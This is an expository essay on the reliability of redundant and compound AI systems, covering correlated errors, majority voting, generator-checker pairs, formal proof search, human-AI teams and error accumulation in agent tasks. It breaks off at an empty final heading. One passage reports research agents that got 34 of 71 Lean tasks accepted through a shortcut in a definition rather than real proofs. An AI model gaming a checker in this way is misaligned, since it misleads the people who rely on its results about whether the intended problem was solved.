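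The method relies on independent teams making different mistakes, since several copies of one program would all contain the same ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They agreed not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

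Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 130 would be expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The most striking overlap was between two programs from different universities. The Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and the California program on 936, so they would have failed together less than once on average if their failures were independent. Yet the California program failed on every input that the Virginia program got wrong, so it would have been useless as a backup for it.

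About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The group's most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the shared ones. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce the shared faults.

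The experiment covered one fairly short program, and supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of the critics had described their work inaccurately. They concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but may still be worth building. Their data support this. No more than eight programs ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs. Six of the programs were also right on every input, but nobody could have identified them with certainty beforehand.

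Language models may be even more alike than student programmers, since they often learn from overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
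| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression on HELM implies that when two average models from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 per cent. Replacing both models in a pair with better ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining errors more alike.

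The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often they fail on the same question. It does show how likely two wrong models are to agree, and so to outvote a third that is right. If three models are each right 80 per cent of the time and fail independently, exactly two will be wrong on 9.6 per cent of questions. If wrong answers to a four-option question fall at random, the two wrong models agree and outvote the right one on 3.2 per cent of questions. If they agree 60 per cent of the time, they do so on 5.8 per cent. When the two wrong models disagree, all three answers differ, and the system can at least detect a problem. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option attracts many models and a mistake in the answer key can cause several models to be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

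Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which works like a parallel system for applicants because each needs only one interview. Each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants probably suited the job badly, so the gap doesn't come from shared error alone, but the result shows that 20 rankings can add little when they are similar.

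### The beta-factor model

Engineers often estimate the damage from common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into a shared part, which disables all the components at once, and a separate part that affects each one independently. For n identical components in parallel, each with failure probability f and a shared fraction β, the system fails with probability

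F = βf + (1 − βf) · [(f − βf) / (1 − βf)]^n

The term βf is the chance that the common cause occurs. The term in square brackets is the chance that any one component fails when the common cause does not occur. The table shows the number of system failures per 10,000 requests when each component fails 5 per cent of the time.

| Components in parallel | No shared failures | One tenth shared | Half shared |
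| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 70 | 256 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 51 | 250 |
| Very many | 0 | 50 | 250 |

Even when one failure in ten is shared, the second component removes most of the failures, the third removes a few more, and the rest add almost nothing. At that point a developer gains more by addressing the common cause, for example by giving the components different sources of information, than by adding components.

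The beta-factor model is crude because a common cause disables either every component or none. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, shared faults affected between two and eight programs out of 27, so a large enough majority could still outvote them. Pivato (2017) proves more generally, in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, that a well-chosen voting rule still approaches the right answer in a very large group of correlated voters, as long as the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their judgements move together, becomes small as the group grows. Under the beta-factor model, the average covariance never becomes small, because each new component shares the same common cause. A developer who adds another language model to a vote therefore needs to know whether it makes the same mistakes as the models already voting.

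### Three models vote on chemical hazards

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable*, applied these methods to a working AI system. Its agents find a chemical's page in the European Chemicals Agency's database, capture the page as images and read off its hazard statements, the coded warnings listed for the substance. The researchers tripled only the last step, giving the same saved images to three models: GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can run on their own computers. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the listed statements.

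The system votes on each statement separately and keeps those that at least two models report. This protects it better than voting on whole answers. If one model omits the first statement and another omits the second, both answers are wrong, but each statement still has two votes, so the combined answer is right.

Each model processed nine substances ten times. The table gives the number of failures, leaving out three Gemini calls lost to server errors.

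| System | Substances with one statement | Substances with several statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, so a company that had chosen Qwen would have gained a great deal from it, but one that had chosen GPT-5-mini would have gained nothing. This follows from the rule about odds. When two models fail as often as Gemini and Qwen did on the harder substances, a vote with an independent third model is better than the third model alone only if the third fails more than about 8 per cent of the time.

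The vote failed once, because of how the system handled a missing answer. On one run with acetone, a server error removed Gemini's answer, and the system then required the two remaining models to agree. This turned the two-out-of-three system into a series system of two. Qwen left out a statement that GPT-5-mini had found, so the statement got only one of the two votes it needed.

Tunctürk and colleagues allow for the possibility that the vote itself goes wrong. If Φ is the probability that at least two models fail and v is the probability that the voter fails, the system fails with probability

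F = v + (1 − v)Φ

However good the models are, F cannot fall below v. Von Neumann found the same lower limit for his majority organ. Tunctürk and colleagues tried several values of v rather than measuring it, and assumed that four fifths of requests concern substances with several statements. With v at 0.001, the estimated failure rate of the system was between 3.6 and 6.2 per cent. At 0.05 it was between 8.3 and 10.8 per cent, only slightly better than Gemini alone, at 8.2 to 12.6 per cent. A few lines of code that count votes should seldom fail. But if the orchestrator merges the answers by reading them, v includes its misreadings and could be much higher.

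The estimates hardly changed when the researchers varied the fraction of failures that the models shared. With a perfect voter, raising it from none to all moved the upper estimate only from 6.1 to 7.1 per cent. They defined the fraction as a share of the failures of the strongest model, GPT-5-mini, which had almost none. The calculation therefore leaves out the overlap between Gemini's and Qwen's failures, which would do the most harm.

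This result depended on very few substances. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's 30 came from three substances that it got wrong on every run. If the models had failed independently, both would have failed on about three of the same runs. They never did, because the substance Gemini got wrong was not among Qwen's three. If it had been, the vote would have failed on at least seven of the 70 runs. Tunctürk and colleagues put the chance of no overlap at 4 in 7 if the failures fell on substances at random, so the result is only weak evidence that the models' errors are unrelated.

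The 70 runs therefore contain much less information than 70 separate substances would. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the estimated ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped, so they could not tell which was better. They had also picked the nine substances for convenience. Since the hazard classifications are public, the models may have remembered some answers instead of reading them. All three models received the same saved pages, so no vote could have corrected a wrong page. The researchers conclude that voting protected the system against its weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. They advise developers to compare a redundant system with the best single model instead of the average one.

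### Many copies of one model

The repeated runs also indicate what would happen if a developer asked one model several times and took the majority answer. Ten copies of Qwen would have failed on the same three substances as one copy. On Gemini's difficult substance, where it failed in seven runs out of ten, a majority of three independent runs would fail about 78 per cent of the time. Condorcet's condition has to hold for the particular substance, because a model that is right 90 per cent of the time overall can still be wrong more often than not on one substance, and voting then makes it more consistently wrong. Both models ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the random variation between runs, so copies with more variation might do somewhat better.

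Copies can also receive different instructions. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* analyzes mathematically when combining their outputs yields something that no instruction to a single copy could produce. In its setup, the developer wants a particular output, such as a reading list with a certain balance of topics, but can describe it only in coarse terms. Each copy produces the output that scores best on its instructions, within the limits of what the model can do.

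It finds that the combination must do at least one of the following:

- It may lie outside what the model can produce alone, which the paper calls feasibility expansion. If every copy invents some references but they invent different ones, keeping only the references on which they agree can give a cleaner list than any copy could write.
- It may contain more kinds of content than any of the separate outputs, which the paper calls support expansion. Merging one copy's list on economics with another's on engineering does this.
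- It may move away from the limits of the model's ability when the separate outputs sit right at them. The paper's term is binding set contraction. Two lists that are as lopsided as the model can make them, in opposite directions, may average out to a balanced one.

The paper proves that a way of combining outputs adds nothing if it does none of these, however poor the developer's instructions are. Doing one of them isn't always enough, so the paper also gives stricter conditions for exactly when combining outputs helps. In a small experiment, it constructed combinations of each kind from reading lists written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and each gave the developer outputs that a single copy had not.

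The theorem doesn't cover random slips, because each copy in the model always performs as well as its instructions allow. A majority vote can still remove slips that vary from run to run. It can't help with Qwen's omissions, which were the same every time, but different instructions might. Each of Qwen's wrong answers left out one statement, so a developer could ask several copies to read different parts of the page and keep every statement that any of them reports. This would be both support expansion and a polyarchy, so the system would find more of the real hazards but also report more false ones.

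## The amplification view: each part makes the others worth more

The houseplant assistant's disease model and search tool amplify each other if the search tool can find the right remedy only with the right diagnosis. A better disease model then makes the search tool more valuable.

A developer can tell amplification from substitution by measuring the system four times: with old versions of both components, with only the first upgraded, with only the second upgraded, and with both. The components amplify each other if the gain from both upgrades exceeds the sum of the gains from each alone:

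F(both) − F(neither) > [F(first) − F(neither)] + [F(second) − F(neither)]

If the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, the components are substitutes. The same test works when a developer adds components instead of upgrading them.

Mathematicians call a function supermodular if every pair of inputs passes this test from every starting point, with ties counting as passes. Donald Topkis developed much of the theory, and the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied it to factories in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990). Unlike the cross derivative, the definition covers yes-or-no choices, such as whether to buy flexible machines. It also helps explain why firms change many practices at once. Switching to flexible machines or to small batches may be unprofitable on its own, even when switching to both is profitable.

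The table applies the test to two components of quality 0.50 that a developer can upgrade to 0.90.

| Rule | Neither | One upgraded | Both upgraded | Sum of separate gains | Gain from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
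| Parallel | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Under the product rule, improving both parts together always gains more than the sum of the gains from improving each alone. The difference is the product of the two improvements, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Kremer's firms gain by putting good workers together because of the same inequality. The formula also implies the weakest-link warning, since any upgrade is worth less when the other part is weak.

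These gains are in percentage points, the better unit for a company that earns money for each completed request. Under the product rule, the percentage increase from each upgrade is the same whether or not the other is made.

### A generator and a checker

Amplification is easiest to see in a system with a generator, which proposes answers, and a checker, which accepts or rejects them. Suppose the generator is right once in 1,000 tries, the checker accepts every right answer, and the system returns the first accepted answer. Without a checker, the system has to pick an answer at random.

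| Checker | One try | 5,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 0.1% | 99.3% |

Extra tries and a checker raise the success rate only when combined. If each try has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 5,000 independent tries with a reliable checker give a 99.3 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

A small flaw in the checker removes most of that gain. In 5,000 tries the generator produces about 5 right answers and 4,995 wrong ones, and the flawed checker accepts about 50 of the wrong ones, so only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers are right. More tries don't help, because they produce right and wrong answers in the same ratio. The checker now limits the system. Cutting its false-acceptance rate by one percentage point, to zero, raises the system's success rate to 99.3 per cent, while adding one point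 to the generator's success rate raises it only to 53 per cent.

Whether a better generator and a better checker amplify each other depends on how many tries the system gets. Suppose the generator improves from one right answer in 1,000 to one in 100. With 100 tries, this raises the success rate by 37 percentage points with the flawed checker and 54 with the perfect one, so the two improvements amplify each other. With 5,000 tries, it raises the rate by 41 points with the flawed checker but less than one with the perfect one, because a perfect checker substitutes for a good generator when there are many tries.

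### Geometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that deduces every fact it can from a geometry problem's premises. If the engine doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model adds a new point to the diagram and the engine tries again. A useless point wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the system with simpler versions on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

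| System | Problems solved, of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points suggested by hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

GPT-4 was a leading general model at the time, while AlphaGeometry's language model had trained on 100 million artificial proofs. With the engine present, replacing GPT-4 with the trained model added ten solved problems. Trinh and colleagues did not report how the trained model did without the engine. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the next version's models produced no complete proofs without it, although most of their individual steps were valid. A better language model therefore seems to have added about ten solved problems with the engine and none without it.

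Wu's method, an older technique that turns geometry into algebra, interacts with AlphaGeometry differently. Adding it to the first version's engine raised the number of problems solved from 14 to 21. When *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) pooled it with the full AlphaGeometry, the number rose only from 25 to 27. The method added less when the language model was present, so it works as a substitute for that model.

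AlphaGeometry gained less and less from more search, and it still solved 21 of the 30 problems with less than 2 per cent of its search budget. Repeated tries had a larger measured effect in AlphaGeometry 2 because its developers also tested a single attempt. On 26 problems that need an added point, its models solved 2 with one suggestion each and 9 with 32 varied suggestions. The complete system, which runs several kinds of search at once and lets them share the facts they prove, solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems, compared with 16 for the engine alone.

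Six of the eight unsolved problems could not be written in the system's geometry language, for example because they involve inequalities. The other two call for advanced techniques that the engine lacks. They may be solvable without those techniques, but the solutions would be longer and need more added points. For these eight problems, a richer problem language or a stronger engine would probably help more than a better language model.

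### Programs with a score

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that applies the same pairing to computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and a database supplies good versions for the next round. One of its programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which dated from Strassen's work 56 years earlier, needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent.

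Much of the design went into keeping the evaluator from accepting wrong answers. A nearly exact matrix method could pass a numerical test and still be wrong, so the evaluator rounds the method's entries to whole or half numbers before scoring. When AlphaEvolve rewrote code that runs on AI chips, a test on random inputs filtered the proposals, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

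The developers also removed components one at a time, including the database of earlier programs, the background information in the prompts, and the larger language model. Each removal clearly worsened the results on matrix multiplication. These results don't show whether the components amplify one another, because testing that also requires versions with most of the components missing. None of the experiments removed the evaluator, the component that would stand out in the calculation above.

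*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. When the task was to pack 32 circles into a square, only the complete system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, a basic configuration matched the complete system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Extra evaluations could therefore make up for the missing components with 26 circles, but they did not with 32 circles within the budget.

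### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, the checker can be almost perfect. Lean is a language for writing proofs as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the last. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that readers need to trust only this program, not the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof.

Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, tested several ways of using language models with Lean on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a North American undergraduate contest whose median score that year was 2 out of 120.

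| System | Problems solved, of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, 128 separate tries | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialist in Lean, 128 separate tries | 0 |
| Hilbert, an agent that combines the two models | 4 |
| LEAP, an agent that uses only Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 |

Two models that solve no problems alone but four together pass the test for amplification. The pairing isn't the only cause, because Hilbert is also an agent that builds its proofs in several steps. LEAP did better without the specialist. It attempts a proof and revises it using Lean's error messages. If that fails, it breaks the theorem into smaller claims called lemmas, and a second call to the language model judges whether the split makes the problem easier.

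LEAP's plan is a network of series and parallel systems. A theorem can be split into lemmas in several ways, and only one split has to succeed, but LEAP has to prove every lemma in that split. It keeps each proved lemma, so a failure elsewhere in the plan doesn't undo that work.

An experiment by Kung and colleagues shows how little a strong component can add when paired with a weak one. They gave Gemini correct proofs of 60 olympiad-style problems in ordinary language and asked it only to translate them into Lean. Within 128 tries, it solved 20 per cent of the easier half and 3.3 per cent of the harder half, the same shares as without the proofs, because the limiting component was writing valid Lean code. LEAP, which received no proofs, solved 83.3 and 56.7 per cent.

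The same experiment undermines the assumption, in the calculation with 5,000 tries, that every try has an equal chance of success. On the easier half, Gemini's tries without a supplied proof succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time on average. If every problem had that chance, 128 tries would solve 99.8 per cent of them. Gemini solved 20 per cent, so its successes came from a few problems and it failed every try on the others. A perfect checker can find a rare right answer only if the generator produces one.

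Open research problems show the same limit. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's most elaborate agent solved 9 of 353 open problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The agent could call on AlphaProof, a specialist in Lean, and an evolutionary algorithm coordinated its parts. A news post, *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026), says that a basic agent alternating between a language model and Lean's error messages also proved all nine. LEAP proved them too. The extra components may therefore have added little to what the language model and Lean could do together on these nine problems.

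Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but not whether the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a group of research agents in 2026 that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. A logically perfect checker can therefore accept many proofs that don't solve the intended problem. People often supply the missing check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that experts wrote the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 olympiad in Lean by hand before AlphaProof attempted them. *Turing Agent* (2026) mentions a system called Theo that partly automates this check by testing its proposed definitions in auxiliary lemmas.

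### When a group can do what no member can

A generator and a checker divide the work in a fixed way. *Raven* (2026), a paper from the company EverMind AI, examines more generally when an orchestrator with several agents can reliably do a task that none of them can do alone. It counts an attempt as successful only if the result is correct and the total cost, including planning and communication, stays within a budget B. Each agent working alone gets the same budget for the whole task.

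The paper proves that the group has a new ability if

(1 − η)(1 − ε) ≥ 1 − δ > the best single agent's success rate

Here η is the largest chance that the orchestrator fails to find a workable plan, ε is the sum of the failure probabilities of all the agent calls and handoffs in the plan, and 1 − δ is the success rate that the user requires. In a workable plan, each step delivers what the next one needs. The failure probabilities must describe how each agent performs at its own step of the plan, so a benchmark average isn't enough.

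For example, a plan with three agent calls and two handoffs might have a 3 per cent chance of failure at each, and the orchestrator might fail to plan 2 per cent of the time. The group succeeds at least 0.98 × 0.85 = 83 per cent of the time. If the user requires 80 per cent and the best single agent reaches 60, the group can do a task that no single agent can do reliably enough. The proof adds the failure probabilities, so it holds even when failures aren't independent, but its guarantee is slightly weaker than the 84 per cent given by the product rule and falls to zero at 34 operations. The amplification result therefore depends on a series system, in which every step has to succeed, and each added agent has to contribute enough to outweigh the risk of its own call and handoffs.

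*Raven* calls the agents' abilities complementary if some agent can do each step reliably but no agent can do all of them. Complementarity alone is not enough for a new ability, because a single agent might solve the whole task in another way. The condition for a new ability therefore also includes the best single agent's success rate on the whole task.

The task in the paper's own example is to say whether two hidden bits differ, where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One agent can read only the first bit, another can read only the second, and a third can compare two bits but read neither. Each agent alone is right half the time, and together they are always right. Reading one bit adds nothing to the success rate and reading both adds 50 points, so the two reading tools pass the test for amplification. But *Raven* points out that one agent with both reading tools would do just as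 well, so splitting access to the bits between agents has no advantage here.

These are sufficient conditions, and the paper doesn't claim that its system meets them. Its test of orchestration compares proposed plans with reference plans before any agent starts work. Raven's plans exactly matched the references about 10 percentage points more often than the strongest rival's did. The paper says that these scores need to be supplemented with measurements of finished tasks and their full cost, and that only matched comparisons with single agents can test for new abilities.

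### People and AI systems together

Experiments with people are the main evidence against the idea that combining different abilities usually helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

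| Comparison | Hedges' g |
| --- | --- |
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, when the person was better alone | 0.46 |
| Same, when the AI system was better alone | −0.54 |
| Same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 |

People did better with AI systems than without them, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. A combination that does no better than its better member also fails the test for amplification, provided that each member alone does better than having neither. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between it and the loss on decision tasks is statistically significant.

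Most of the experiments paired a generator with a checker. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI system gave its input and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. They cite a study that used one design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent.

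If the person and the AI system made independent errors, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would give 88 per cent accuracy on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. The combination came close to the limit on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. The AI system was equally accurate on both tasks, while people were hardly better than chance on the reviews and so made poor checkers.

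The results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. Telling people how confident the AI system was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI system separate subtasks in advance. The average of their four results was positive, at 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be chance. Publication bias is unlikely to have caused the overall loss, since it would normally favour studies that found gains.

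The experiments are older than most current AI systems, and in almost all of them two decision makers did the same job. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI system can't do alone, because those provide no baseline. Their result is therefore strong evidence against adding a human reviewer who is worse at the task than the AI system, but much weaker evidence against pairs like AlphaGeometry's language model and engine, where each component does work the other can't.

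## Whether errors are caught before they spread

Under the product rule, every error is final. If the houseplant assistant's disease model names the wrong disease, the search tool finds the wrong remedy and the owner gets a wrong answer, as in any series system. If a checker detects the mistake and asks the model to look again, the same error adds only one extra call. Two people who agree on the quality of every component can therefore make very different forecasts for a long chain if they disagree about how many errors the system catches in time.

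### The repaired step

Suppose that a step gives a right output with probability s. A checker detects a share d of the wrong outputs, and the system then tries the step again, as many times as it needs. The checker never rejects a right output, and every try has the same chance of success. Each try ends in a right output (probability s), a silent error that passes to the next step (probability (1 − s)(1 − d)), or a detected error that leads to another try. Detected errors only delay the result, so they drop out of the calculation, and the step ends right with probability

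s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

The table uses steps that succeed 95 per cent of the time.

| Share of errors detected | Step ends right | 100 steps all end right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.950 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.9948 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.9989 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 95% |

The repairs take little work. With d = 0.9, a step takes 1.05 tries on average, so a 100-step chain needs about five extra tries, plus the checks. A system that could check only the finished result, and had to start again after each failure, would need about 170 complete runs on average to get one right.

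Improving the component also helps. Raising s to 0.99 lifts the success rate of the 100-step chain to 37 per cent without a checker and to 90 per cent with a checker at d = 0.9. The joint gain is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so a better component and a better checker are mild substitutes here.

Real checkers also reject some right outputs, and real systems stop trying at some point. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, allow for both. In their model, each step gets at most R tries, and the whole task stops if a step runs out. The checker rejects any one try with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of the outputs that it accepts are wrong. A chain of N steps then finishes with every step right with a probability of at least

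[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

In their made-up example, a 100-step task allows 12 tries per step, the checker rejects half of all tries, and 1 accepted output in 5,000 is wrong. The task succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time and uses fewer than 200 tries on average. Allowing more tries lowers ρ^R, the chance that a step runs out of tries, but doesn't change α, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If s, the chance that a try is correct, is 0.95, the checker has to catch 98 per cent of errors for a 100-step chain to have a 90 per cent chance of success, and 99.8 per cent for a 1,000-step chain. A weaker checker may be enough if later steps can correct earlier ones.

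Some errors cannot be repaired even when the system notices them. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, uses the term "goal loss" for an action after which the task can no longer succeed unless the system can undo it, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Suppose the system catches and retries every ordinary error, but one try in 200 ends in an irreversible error. A step with s = 0.95 then succeeds with probability 0.95/0.955, and the 100-step chain succeeds only 59 per cent of the time. Wang shows that this risk can limit a system's performance no matter how many calls it makes, and that the order in which the system carries out its actions can reduce the risk.

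### Whether agents fail like chains

If agents seldom repair their errors, their success should fall at a steady rate as tasks get longer. Data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, can be used to test this. METR gives agents software and research tasks and times people on the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

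Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. This is the chain model with each minute as a step. The success rate of an agent with a one-hour horizon would then halve with each extra hour of task length, to 25 per cent for two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent for four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, which implies a failure rate of about 1.2 per cent a minute.

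Under the model, an agent's 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of its 50 per cent horizon. Ord checked this against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. He concluded that long tasks probably consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

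People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Their success rate fell to about 50 per cent on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 per cent of the 12-hour tasks. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but noted that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

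A constant failure rate fits the agents' horizons less well across many models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own paper, found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, where a constant rate predicts about three times. Researchers then fitted a more flexible Weibull curve, in which success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/c)^κ), where c sets the scale. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when κ is below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that these fits gave a κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. METR's ratios correspond to a κ between about 0.6 and 0.8, which is within the range for the best models. Ord withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

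If the failure rate fell during a task, an agent that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. Zhao proves that the curves can't establish that the rate falls. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The failure rate never changes within a task. The agent completes 73 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 45 per cent of one-hour tasks and 36 per cent of two-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 73 per cent at 15 minutes would give only 28 per cent at one hour and 8 per cent at two hours. The rate seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

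Repeated runs of the same task provide evidence, missing from the curves, about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao shows that this holds however much the tasks differ in difficulty, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and that runs of the same task are independent. If the rate rises during a task, the chance of two successes should instead match the chance of one success on a task less than twice as long, and if it falls, on a task more than twice as long.

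Zhao applied the test to METR's two public data releases, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. In the newer release, the equivalent task for the median model was about 1.6 times as long. No model in either release showed clear evidence of a failure rate that falls during a task. All five leading models in the older release showed clear evidence of a rate that rises, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a fault. Results from the newer release were less consistent: three of the five leading models that allowed the comparison between batches showed clear evidence of a rising rate, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured instead of estimated.

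A rising rate could mean that errors accumulate within a task. It could also mean that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent, in which case the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how many steps it has. Zhao notes that researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

Other evidence suggests that early steps do affect later ones. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents that completed 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks but fewer than 10 per cent when the same tasks came inside a longer history of interaction. The agents lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops, although the information they needed was still available.

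### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, uses a simulated computer network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In 2026 it reported 3 complete runs out of 10, and later 6 out of 10. If the steps were equally hard and independent, the success rates per step would be the 32nd roots of 0.3 and 0.6, which are 96.3 and 98.4 per cent. On those assumptions, cutting the error rate per step from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent would double the number of complete runs.

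These per-step rates are very uncertain. With only 10 runs, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the improvement from 3 to 6 could be chance. The steps also probably differ in difficulty. If 30 of them always succeeded and the other two each succeeded 55 per cent of the time, the agent would still complete about 3 runs in 10. A developer would then need to improve only those two steps, and the average of 96.3 per cent would not describe any of the 32. The average also combines two abilities, getting a step right the first time and recovering when it goes wrong.

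### A million steps without an error

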